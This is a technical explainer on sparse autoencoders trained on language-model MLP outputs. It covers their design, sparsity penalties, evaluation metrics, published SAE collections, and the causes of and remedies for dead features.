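# Comparing and transferring model representations with sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs

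## How does a sparse autoencoder represent an MLP's output?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It represents each activation vector as a short list of active features, then reconstructs the vector from that list. The features come from a learned dictionary that may hold tens of thousands. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, where they try to explain what a network does by breaking down its internal computations, because a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one feature that responds to Arabic script and another that responds to DNA sequences.

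Features of this kind might also help compare models. Two language models trained separately represent information in vectors whose coordinates have no shared meaning. The seventh coordinate in one model bears no particular relation to the seventh in the other, and the vectors may have different numbers of coordinates. If an SAE could rewrite both models' activations as lists of nameable features, those lists might make it possible to compare the models or transfer information from one to the other. Whether an SAE trained on MLP outputs can do this depends first on what an MLP output contains and how much of it the SAE keeps.

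### What an MLP layer adds

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately. Each part takes the residual stream as input, computes a vector of the same length and adds that vector to the stream.

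Let $u$ be the normalised residual stream at one token. In its plainest form the MLP computes

$$h = \phi(W_{up}\,u + b_{up}), \qquad m = W_{down}\,h + b_{down}.$$

The matrix $W_{up}$ turns $u$ into a usually longer vector $h$, whose entries are the layer's hidden neurons. The function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. The simplest choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. $W_{down}$ then turns the result into the MLP output $m$, which has the same length as the residual stream. Adding $m$ to the stream changes it from $r$ to $r + m$.

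Llama, Gemma and Qwen models also multiply the neurons entry by entry by a second matrix product, but the output is still $W_{down}$ times a vector of neurons. Gemma 2 then normalises this output before adding it to the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* on the normalised output, which is the vector the layer adds.

### Neurons, output and residual stream

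Researchers have trained SAEs on the neuron activations $h$, the output $m$ and the residual stream. A result for one of these vectors may not hold for another, because the three contain different information.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the neuron activations $h$ of a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features and were trained on 8 billion samples. Each feature is a pattern across neurons, which affects the rest of the model only through $W_{down}$, so they had to multiply a feature's direction by $W_{down}$ before estimating its effect on the model's predictions. Since $W_{down}$ usually maps many neurons onto fewer output coordinates, different neuron patterns can produce the same output. An SAE on $h$ may therefore distinguish states that make no difference to any later layer.

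An SAE on $m$ works with what the layer passes on and with nothing else. How little that can be is clear from the residual stream after layer $\ell$, which is a sum:

$$r_\ell = r_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (a_i + m_i).$$

Here $r_0$ is the token's initial vector, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $i$. Each layer's MLP output is one term in the sum. Suppose an early layer has added the information that the text is in French, and layer 20 adds nothing about language. A feature for French can then be active in the residual stream after layer 20 but absent from the code for that layer's MLP output. Its absence would not be evidence that the model fails to represent French.

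Several layers may also each contribute part of one feature. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained *Llama Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and found that SAEs on single components generally did worse than those on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because each component supplies only a small fraction of certain features, and these fractions may act as noise in training. This matters when comparing models, because two models could divide the same work differently among their layers and so differ at every MLP while agreeing in the residual stream.

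There is some evidence that MLP outputs also differ in kind from residual-stream and attention activations. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of residual-stream and attention SAEs rises with token position and then levels off, whereas the error of MLP SAEs peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly. They speculate that MLPs do much local processing that needs little context, such as recognising short runs of words.

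### Why the dictionary is wider than the activation

A dictionary is useful because many neurons do not stand for a single concept. One neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, so when there are more than $n$ features, activity along one direction also registers as a little activity along others. This interference is tolerable as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one token.

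Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network whose neurons each represent a single concept, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain the failure with a toy network that has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for one context, the network predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training favors the mixed neuron because its loss is lower. The concepts therefore have to be separated after training, from outside the model.

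A sparse autoencoder's dictionary for an MLP output with $n$ coordinates has $M$ directions, where $M$ is larger than $n$. $M$ is the dictionary's width, and $M/n$ is its expansion factor. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and the Llama Scope dictionaries have 32,768 or 131,072 directions, so their expansion factors are 8 and 32.

Infinitely many codes of length $M$ give the same vector of length $n$, but the right code can be found by assuming that it has few nonzero entries. Even with this assumption, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known for it. An SAE instead computes an approximation in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues regarded this partly as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should have about the same power.

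All of this rests on a contested hypothesis. He et al. acknowledge published counterexamples in which networks store information nonlinearly, but still treat superposition as a useful framework. Bricken et al. leave open whether models are in some basic sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The ReLU autoencoder

Write $x$ for the activation, here the MLP output. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the design of Bricken and colleagues as the baseline for later work:

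$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder subtracts the bias $b_{dec}$, which serves as a centre for the data, from the MLP output $x$. To detect each of the $M$ features, it takes the inner product of the result with that feature's row of $W_{enc}$, adds the feature's bias from $b_{enc}$ and sets negative values to zero. If the feature's bias is negative, the inner product must exceed the bias's magnitude for the feature to activate. The resulting list $f$ of $M$ activations is the code. Each feature also has a column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$, which the decoder multiplies by the activation $f_i$. The decoder sums these products and adds $b_{dec}$ back, so that $x \approx b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i d_i$.

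Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights and biases to lower the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the code's entries. Without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without disentangling anything, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions. The penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, but it uses the sum instead because a count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training.

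An example with two output coordinates and three features shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Let the output be $(1.2, 1.6)$, let $b_{dec}$ be zero, and let the decoder directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The code $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ rebuilds the output exactly from the first two features. The code $(0, 0, 2)$ also rebuilds it exactly, because $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$. Both codes have zero squared error, but the L1 penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first and $2\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature. No exact code has a lower penalty, because the coefficients of unit-length directions cannot sum to less than the length of the vector they build, which is 2 here.

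This argument depends on the decoder directions having unit length. If the third direction were $(0.06, 0.08)$, its coefficient would have to be 20, and the pair would have the lower penalty. If the lengths were unconstrained, an SAE could also halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing any reconstruction, and it could do this repeatedly. Bricken and colleagues therefore fixed the length of every decoder direction at one.

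The encoder needs its own weights to produce the better code, because detecting a feature is different from adding its direction to the reconstruction. If the encoder's rows were copies of the decoder directions, with no biases, the output $(1.2, 1.6)$ would yield the code $(1.2, 1.6, 2)$, and the decoder would return $(2.4, 3.2)$, twice the correct output. Using the row $(1, -0.75)$ for the first feature removes that feature's contribution to the error, since it gives exactly 0 on $(1.2, 1.6)$ and still gives 1 on $(1, 0)$.

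### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

The penalty that selects the right feature also systematically makes its coefficient too small, an effect called shrinkage. If only the third feature is active, with coefficient $c$, the loss is $(2 - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best coefficient is 1.8 and the reconstruction is $(1.08, 1.44)$. Its loss is $0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76$, compared with 0.8 for the exact code, $c = 2$.

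Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio that equals one when reconstructions have the right size. For ReLU SAEs trained on the neurons of a one-layer model, the ratio was below one and fell further as $\lambda$ rose. They found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with many layers. Scaling the activations back up afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty can also leave the SAE with worse encoder and decoder directions. Their remedy, the Gated SAE, decides which features are active in one step, estimates their strengths in another, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. At several sites, including the MLP outputs of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, it gave better reconstructions than ReLU SAEs at any given sparsity, and it typically needed half as many active features for comparable fidelity.

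Most work now uses one of two simpler encoders. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest feature activations on each token, sets the others to zero and trains on the squared error without an L1 term. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient because this count has no useful gradient of its own. Neither method penalises the size of active features' activations.

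On the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that TopK reduced the number of active features from about 150 to 50, with reconstruction as good or better. Lieberum and colleagues summarise an experiment on all sites at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, in which human raters saw little difference in how interpretable the features of TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were.

The two encoders differ in a way that affects comparisons of representations. JumpReLU applies a threshold to each feature separately, so the number of active features varies from token to token. TopK keeps only the k strongest features, so whether a feature is active also depends on how strong the others in the dictionary are. He and colleagues trained with TopK and then switched to a fixed threshold, partly to avoid this dependence.

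### Measuring a code

The average number of features active on a token is the code's L0; in the example above, one code has an L0 of 2 and the other an L0 of 1. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures,

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0. Published figures do not all follow this formula. Lieberum and colleagues measure against the mean and report the unexplained remainder, whereas the formula in Llama Scope divides by the squared length of $x$ and subtracts no mean. The gap can be large. Take activations whose mean has a squared length of 9, with a variance of 1 around it and a squared error of 0.3: the first formula gives 0.70 and the second 0.97.

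Both L0 and explained variance stop at the activation. Splicing goes further. The researcher replaces the model's activation with the reconstruction, lets the model run on, and records how much worse it predicts the next token. A common way to report the damage is loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{ablated} - L_{spliced}}{L_{ablated} - L_{original}},$$

where ablation means replacing the activation with something uninformative, such as zero or its mean. If a model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.5 under ablation and to 3.1 under splicing, the SAE has recovered 80% of the loss. The figure leans heavily on the site. Ablating the residual stream does far more harm than ablating a single layer's output, and if it drove the loss to 10, the same spliced loss of 3.1 would count as 99% recovered. Loss recovered at an MLP output and loss recovered at the residual stream are therefore not on one scale, and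 recent papers tend to give the plain increase in loss.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and still raise the model's loss when its reconstruction is spliced in to replace them. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but later layers may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. An SAE could therefore explain 99% of the variance and omit the part that determines the next word. A poor reconstruction can also do little harm. Lieberum and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Gemma 2, unexplained variance was roughly the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but splicing raised the loss most at the residual stream. They suggest that this is because one layer's output is typically a small fraction of the stream, so even an error that is large relative to that output is small relative to the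 input to later layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Gemma 3.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the intermediate layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, SAEs on MLP outputs captured notably less variance than SAEs on attention outputs but preserved the model's predictions better when spliced in. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, a higher L0 hardly changed explained variance and generally improved prediction. The model kept most of its performance when MLP-output SAEs were spliced into the first two layers, lost markedly more in the next few, and gradually did better again towards the last layers.

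In the Llama results, unlike the Gemma results, the residual-stream SAEs generally did better on every measure, including splicing loss. The two projects differ in model, encoder and treatment of the MLP output, and neither isolates the cause of the discrepancy. A small splicing loss at an MLP output is weak evidence that the code is complete, because the model might perform almost as well with a poor copy of that one update. A code meant to replace the output elsewhere should also explain much of its variance.

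### Public collections

Training dictionaries for every layer takes a lot of computation. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth as much as training GPT-3. Much research therefore relies on published weights, and four published collections cover MLP outputs.

| Collection | Described by | Models | Widths at the MLP output, every layer | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16,384 and 65,536 (2B); 16,384 and 131,072 (9B) | JumpReLU |
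| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | about 16,000 and 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK, later a threshold |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | about 16,000 and 65,000 (reported for 1.7B) | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope also has dictionaries for the 27B version of Gemma 2, but only on the residual stream. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers MLP outputs at that size too and adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned models. For four layers of each model, it includes SAEs at one combination of width and L0 that differ only in their random seed, which are useful for testing how much a dictionary depends on the seed. The download page for one of these models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, has the MLP-output SAEs for all layers in a separate folder. They are easy to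 confuse with the transcoders next to them, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

According to the June 2026 paper on the Qwen3 collection, the weights would be released "in the coming months". The paper refers to MLP outputs almost throughout, but its list of training locations has "post-MLP residual" instead, so anyone who uses the weights should check which vector the SAEs reconstruct. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Deng, Wang and colleagues, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, all trained on the residual stream.

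## Why do some features never activate, and how much does initialisation decide?

A dictionary of 32,768 features works like a much smaller one if most of its features never activate. Researchers call such features dead, and without precautions they can make up most of a dictionary. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 90% dead features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Dead features add nothing to a code, so two SAEs of the same nominal width can describe their models in very different detail. Researchers have to rule out this difference before they compare two models through their codes.

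Published counts of dead features depend on how much data the researchers checked. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses 100,000 held-out examples. A feature that activates on one token in a million is alive by Gao's threshold but usually dead by Simon's, although Simon and colleagues found that their death rates had levelled off by about 100,000 examples.

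### Why a dead feature stays dead

Before the ReLU, feature $i$ has the value $z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{dec}) + b_i$, called its pre-activation. Here $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder and $b_i$ its bias. The feature's activation is $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss on the encoder row:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\cdot (x - b_{dec}).$$

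The middle factor is 1 when the pre-activation $z_i$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. If $z_i$ is negative on every input, the gradient is always zero, and so is the gradient on $b_i$, which contains the same factor. The gradient on the decoder direction $d_i$ is also zero, because it is proportional to $f_i$. Training therefore doesn't change any of the feature's own parameters, however badly the SAE reconstructs its inputs. $z_i$ can change only through $b_{dec}$, which all the features share and which still receives a gradient.

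In a TopK SAE, a feature can also die even if its pre-activation is positive. If that pre-activation is never among the $k$ largest, the encoder sets the feature's activation to zero on every input, so again no gradient reaches it.

Real activations are not always scattered evenly around zero, so a ReLU feature in a newly initialised SAE can be dead, with a negative pre-activation on every input. If the activations were scattered evenly around zero, a random direction would have a positive inner product with about half of them, and the SAE would start with no dead features.

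### The constant part of the pre-activation

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same design (8,192 features, $k = 64$) on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead features fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. In the layers with many dead features, a few activation coordinates had large values that hardly changed from token to token.

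Let $\mu$ be the mean activation. In their set-up the biases start at zero, so the pre-activation at initialisation splits into two parts:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu \; + \; w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

A feature's pre-activation is the sum of a constant part and a part that varies with the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature whose weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets a constant $+10$ and activates on every input. With a weight of $-0.01$, it gets a constant $-10$. The varying part has a standard deviation of only about 1, so the sum practically never rises above zero.

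The ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate, measures how far the constant part outweighs the varying part. From it Simon and colleagues derive the share of features that are dead before training begins.

Each $w_i$ starts as a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions. Its inner product with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Across features, the constant part therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. The length of $x - \mu$ is typically close to $\lVert \sigma \rVert$, so the varying part has a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.

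A feature with a constant part of $-t$ survives if the varying part exceeds $t$ on at least one input. Among $N$ inputs, the expected number on which this happens is

$$N\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt{d}}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Simon and colleagues draw the line where this number equals one. That happens at $t = C\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. For 100,000 inputs $C$ is about 4.26, so a feature dies if its constant part lies more than 4.26 standard deviations of the varying part below zero. The number of inputs matters little, since $C$ is 3.72 for 10,000 and 4.75 for a million.

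What remains is the share of features whose constant part falls below that line. Dividing the line by the standard deviation of the constant part gives

$$P(\text{dead under ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}}{\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the formula is the same for a model with 768 coordinates and one with 4,096. It is also the same whether the mean is concentrated in one coordinate or spread across many.

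TopK raises the bar. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts differ so much between features that nearly the same $k$ features come out on top for every input. Any other feature has to exceed roughly the constant part of the weakest of these. In a dictionary of $n$ features that value lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero, and the same argument gives

$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

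With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK ($k = 64$, $n = 8{,}192$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% (one in 100,000) | about 3% |
| 4.26 | 16% | 92% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% in the first row is a rough estimate. Under ReLU, the share of dead features cannot exceed one half, because random directions are as likely to point along the mean as against it, but under TopK nearly the whole dictionary can be dead.

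### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues compared these shares with untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead share was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, with no fitted constants. Rank correlation measures only how well the ordering matches, but some of the predicted values are also close. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead under TopK, as the formula predicts.

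The ReLU formula tends to overestimate the number of dead features when activations have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest varying part in the sample typically reached 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, and such extreme values activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

Anyone computing $\gamma$ for another model should first normalise each token's vector, as Simon and colleagues did. Rescaling a vector changes neither the sign nor the order of the pre-activations at initialisation, so it cannot affect which features are dead. However, tokens with very large norms inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ misleadingly low. Without normalisation, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death turned negative in the vision model DINOv3-7B.

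None of this evidence comes from MLP outputs. Simon and colleagues describe their analysis as one of residual-stream activations, and only 87 of the 454 layers belong to language models. The derivation uses only a mean, a spread and a roughly normal shape, so it should apply to MLP outputs too. An MLP output also has an obvious source of a nonzero mean. In the plain form of the layer, its mean is $W_{down}\,\mathbb{E}[h] + b_{down}$. The neurons in $h$ are never negative after a ReLU, so their average is not zero, and $b_{down}$ is the same on every token. The size of this offset relative to the variation has to be measured. It can't be inferred from the residual stream's $\gamma$, because the stream's mean is the sum of the means of many layers.

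Simon and colleagues were able to train an SAE without dead features on every language model they tried. At initialisation, a third of the features were dead in layer 11 of GPT-2, and two thirds in layer 5 of ModernBERT, a text encoder, but training or centring was enough to fix this. However, the largest of these models, Pythia-410M, has only about a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, and 8,192 features is a small dictionary by current standards. The 90% of features that Gao and colleagues report as dead for GPT-2 small comes from a dictionary of about two million. Their standard method already centres the data, so a mean offset is unlikely to be the cause.

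### Can training undo a bad start?

If a constant offset is the only problem, the decoder bias $b_{dec}$ can remove it by learning the mean, but it does so slowly. Simon and colleagues tracked this learning on synthetic activations whose $\gamma$ they could set.

At $\gamma = 20$, the features that were positive but never ranked in the top $k$ became active within about 200,000 steps, because the features in the top $k$ reduced their activations. Features with negative pre-activations stayed dead permanently when the bias was frozen. When the bias was trained, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5, about 90% after two million steps for $\gamma$ near 20, and only 50 to 70% for $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75 to 90% of features were still dead at the end.

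The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. The gradient on an encoder row is multiplied by the input, so it grows with the size of the mean, whereas the gradient on a bias does not. Active features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, and the remaining error then gives the bias only a small gradient. With all other parameters frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

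The absolute size of the mean therefore matters as well as $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 start with the same share of dead features, but AlphaFold3's mean activation vector is about 160 times as long. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

The direct remedy is to set $b_{dec}$ to $\mu$ before training, which removes the constant part from every pre-activation. This step alone cut the share of dead features at initialisation from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low. For layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, the difference persisted through training, with about 75% of features dead at the end without this step and almost none with it.

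The rescued features were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature in that layer's SAE. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features covered 100, and an uncentred one of 8,192 covered 73.

Bricken and colleagues centred their data in 2023, but later work did so inconsistently and without explaining when it matters. The choice of centre can also matter. On 15 of 19 models, the arithmetic mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) gave nearly the same result. On the other four, a few tokens with very large norms pulled the mean away from the typical token. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead without centring, 89% with the mean and none with the median. Gao and colleagues also start from the geometric median, which is the safer default when nobody has examined the outliers in an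 MLP output.

Centring also helped SAEs with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, though the results were more mixed. On AlphaFold3, a centred JumpReLU SAE had no dead features, but more than 640 features were active per input, compared with a target of 64.

### When the variation lies in few directions

Some features are dead even when the data is centred. Simon and colleagues found the extreme case in Evo1, a model of DNA, where 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance. After centring, 73% of features were still dead at initialisation. No pre-activation is permanently negative here, so the cause is competition for the top $k$ places. Features that point along the few dominant directions have by far the largest pre-activations, and the others almost never outrank them.

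Whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance, eliminated these deaths. As Simon and colleagues gradually strengthened the rescaling, the share of dead features fell steadily and reached zero well before the variances were equal. This is good evidence that unequal variance causes the deaths, at least at initialisation. However, whitening changes the training objective, because the SAE must now reconstruct low-variance directions as faithfully as high-variance ones.

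In language models, attention outputs vary less evenly across directions than MLP outputs or the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this evenness with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. It equals the full dimension if activations vary equally in all directions and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The effective rank was about 60% of the dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

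Simon and colleagues also report an effective rank, and advise whitening when it falls below about 2% of the dimension. They take the entropy over variances, which are the squares of the singular values, so their scale differs from Wang and colleagues'. For two directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1, Wang and colleagues' definition gives 1.75 and Simon and colleagues' gives 1.38. The 2% threshold therefore cannot be compared with the 60% and 90% figures.

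Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, places the features where the data varies:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and find their principal directions.
2. Keep the strongest of these, by default 768 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.
3. Project the random decoder directions onto the space that they span.
4. Copy the result, transposed, into the encoder.

The data and the loss stay the same. On the attention outputs of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and $k = 50$, the number of dead features fell from about 16,000 to 4, and the reconstruction error fell by about 5%.

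In a dictionary of a million features, the initialisation alone still left many features dead. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps a running average of past gradients for each parameter. If a feature has long been inactive, this average is out of date, and the update when the feature next activates can be so large that it makes the feature inactive again. They switched to SparseAdam, which updates the averages only when the feature is active. Together, the initialisation and SparseAdam reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

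### What this means for MLP outputs

Most MLP outputs have an effective rank of 90% of the full dimension, so low rank should cause few of their dead features. Wang and colleagues counted the dead features in the Llama Scope dictionaries and found high counts only at the attention outputs, all of which were affected, and at the last two MLP outputs. Those two MLP outputs also have a lower effective rank than the others. This is the most direct evidence on whether low rank causes dead features in MLP outputs, but it is correlational.

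The 90% figure is not universal either. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the MLP output had an effective rank of 1,485 out of 2,560, or 58%. Effective rank is therefore worth measuring for each model and layer, particularly near the end of the network.

An SAE can have many dead features even when the activations it is trained on have a high effective rank. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B after layers 15 and 23, where the effective ranks are almost identical (3,611 and 3,634). With 32,768 features and an L0 of 32, 46% of features were dead at layer 15 but only 0.3% at layer 23, so something other than rank must explain the difference. A mean offset is one candidate, because these SAEs started with both biases at zero, but the paper doesn't report $\gamma$ for either layer. Sparsity clearly plays a part, since only 0.1% of features were dead at layer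 15 when L0 was 128. Wang and colleagues call the causal link between low rank and dead features unresolved.

The paper did not test its subspace initialisation on MLP outputs. On the residual stream after layer 15, which is close to full rank like most MLP outputs, it brought minimal gains. It also failed when training began with many active features and gradually reduced their number, because the features drifted out of the chosen subspace early in training. There is therefore little reason to expect it to help much on most MLP outputs, and the last layers are the most promising place to try it.

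In a 2023 online discussion, a researcher informally reported that SAEs trained on hidden neurons had many features that activated extremely rarely. With the same settings on the MLP outputs of a small two-layer model, some features never activated, but few were extremely rare, and one SAE, probably the last layer's, had no dead features. Both the model and the training site had changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. Still, the observation suggests that death rates for hidden neurons are a poor guide to those for MLP outputs.

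### What the other remedies can revive

Gao and colleagues start each encoder row parallel to the feature's decoder direction, so that a feature at first detects the same direction that it writes. In their tests on GPT-2 small, this substantially improved reconstruction, and together with the auxiliary loss described below it accounted for most of the reduction in dead features. This initialisation cannot counter a mean offset, because the formula for the dead share assumes only that the encoder's directions are random, and they are still random when the decoder shares them. It does not solve the problem of few directions either, since Wang and colleagues used it in their baseline and half of the features died.

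**Starting from data points.** Another option is to set the features' directions to sampled activations, so that each feature responds to at least one real input. The sample has to be centred first, because at high $\gamma$ all raw activations point nearly the same way and the features would start as near-copies of the mean. The evidence for this method is thin. In informal experiments on synthetic data, variants that searched the sample for rare features recovered the known features at best about 10% sooner than a standard random start. The write-up describes its results as inconclusive and gives no count of dead features.

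In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) initialised SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-160M with the weights of a neighbouring layer's SAE. With a tenth of the training data, these matched or beat SAEs trained from scratch. Many features kept their meaning and index, which Ghilardi and colleagues think may make it harder to find features specific to the new layer. They report reconstruction and interpretability, but not dead features. The result may not carry over to MLP outputs. Most of the residual stream passes unchanged from one layer to the next, which helps the method, but the MLP outputs of neighbouring layers are separate additions to the stream and need not resemble each other.

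**Resampling** periodically interrupts training to give dead features new weights that point towards inputs with a high reconstruction error. Because it overwrites the weights, it does not need a gradient and can in principle revive a feature regardless of why it died. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small and ended with few dead features. However, the worst-reconstructed inputs may all lack the same feature, in which case many resampled features will compete to represent it.

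**Ghost gradients** pass a training signal to dead features through a separate reconstruction made by those features. The gradient is scaled by the exponential of the pre-activation, which is about 0.00005 at a pre-activation of $-10$. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients did not fix deaths from a mean offset. The method helped somewhat with features that died during training, for instance under a strong L1 penalty. In a centred SAE on an image generator, a large L1 penalty killed about 80% of the features, although none had been dead at the start.

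To compute the AuxK loss, Gao and colleagues use the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the SAE's error $e = x - \hat{x}$. They add the squared error of this reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight, typically $1/32$. This increases computation by about 10%. Together with the matched encoder, AuxK kept the share of dead features at 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4's residual stream.

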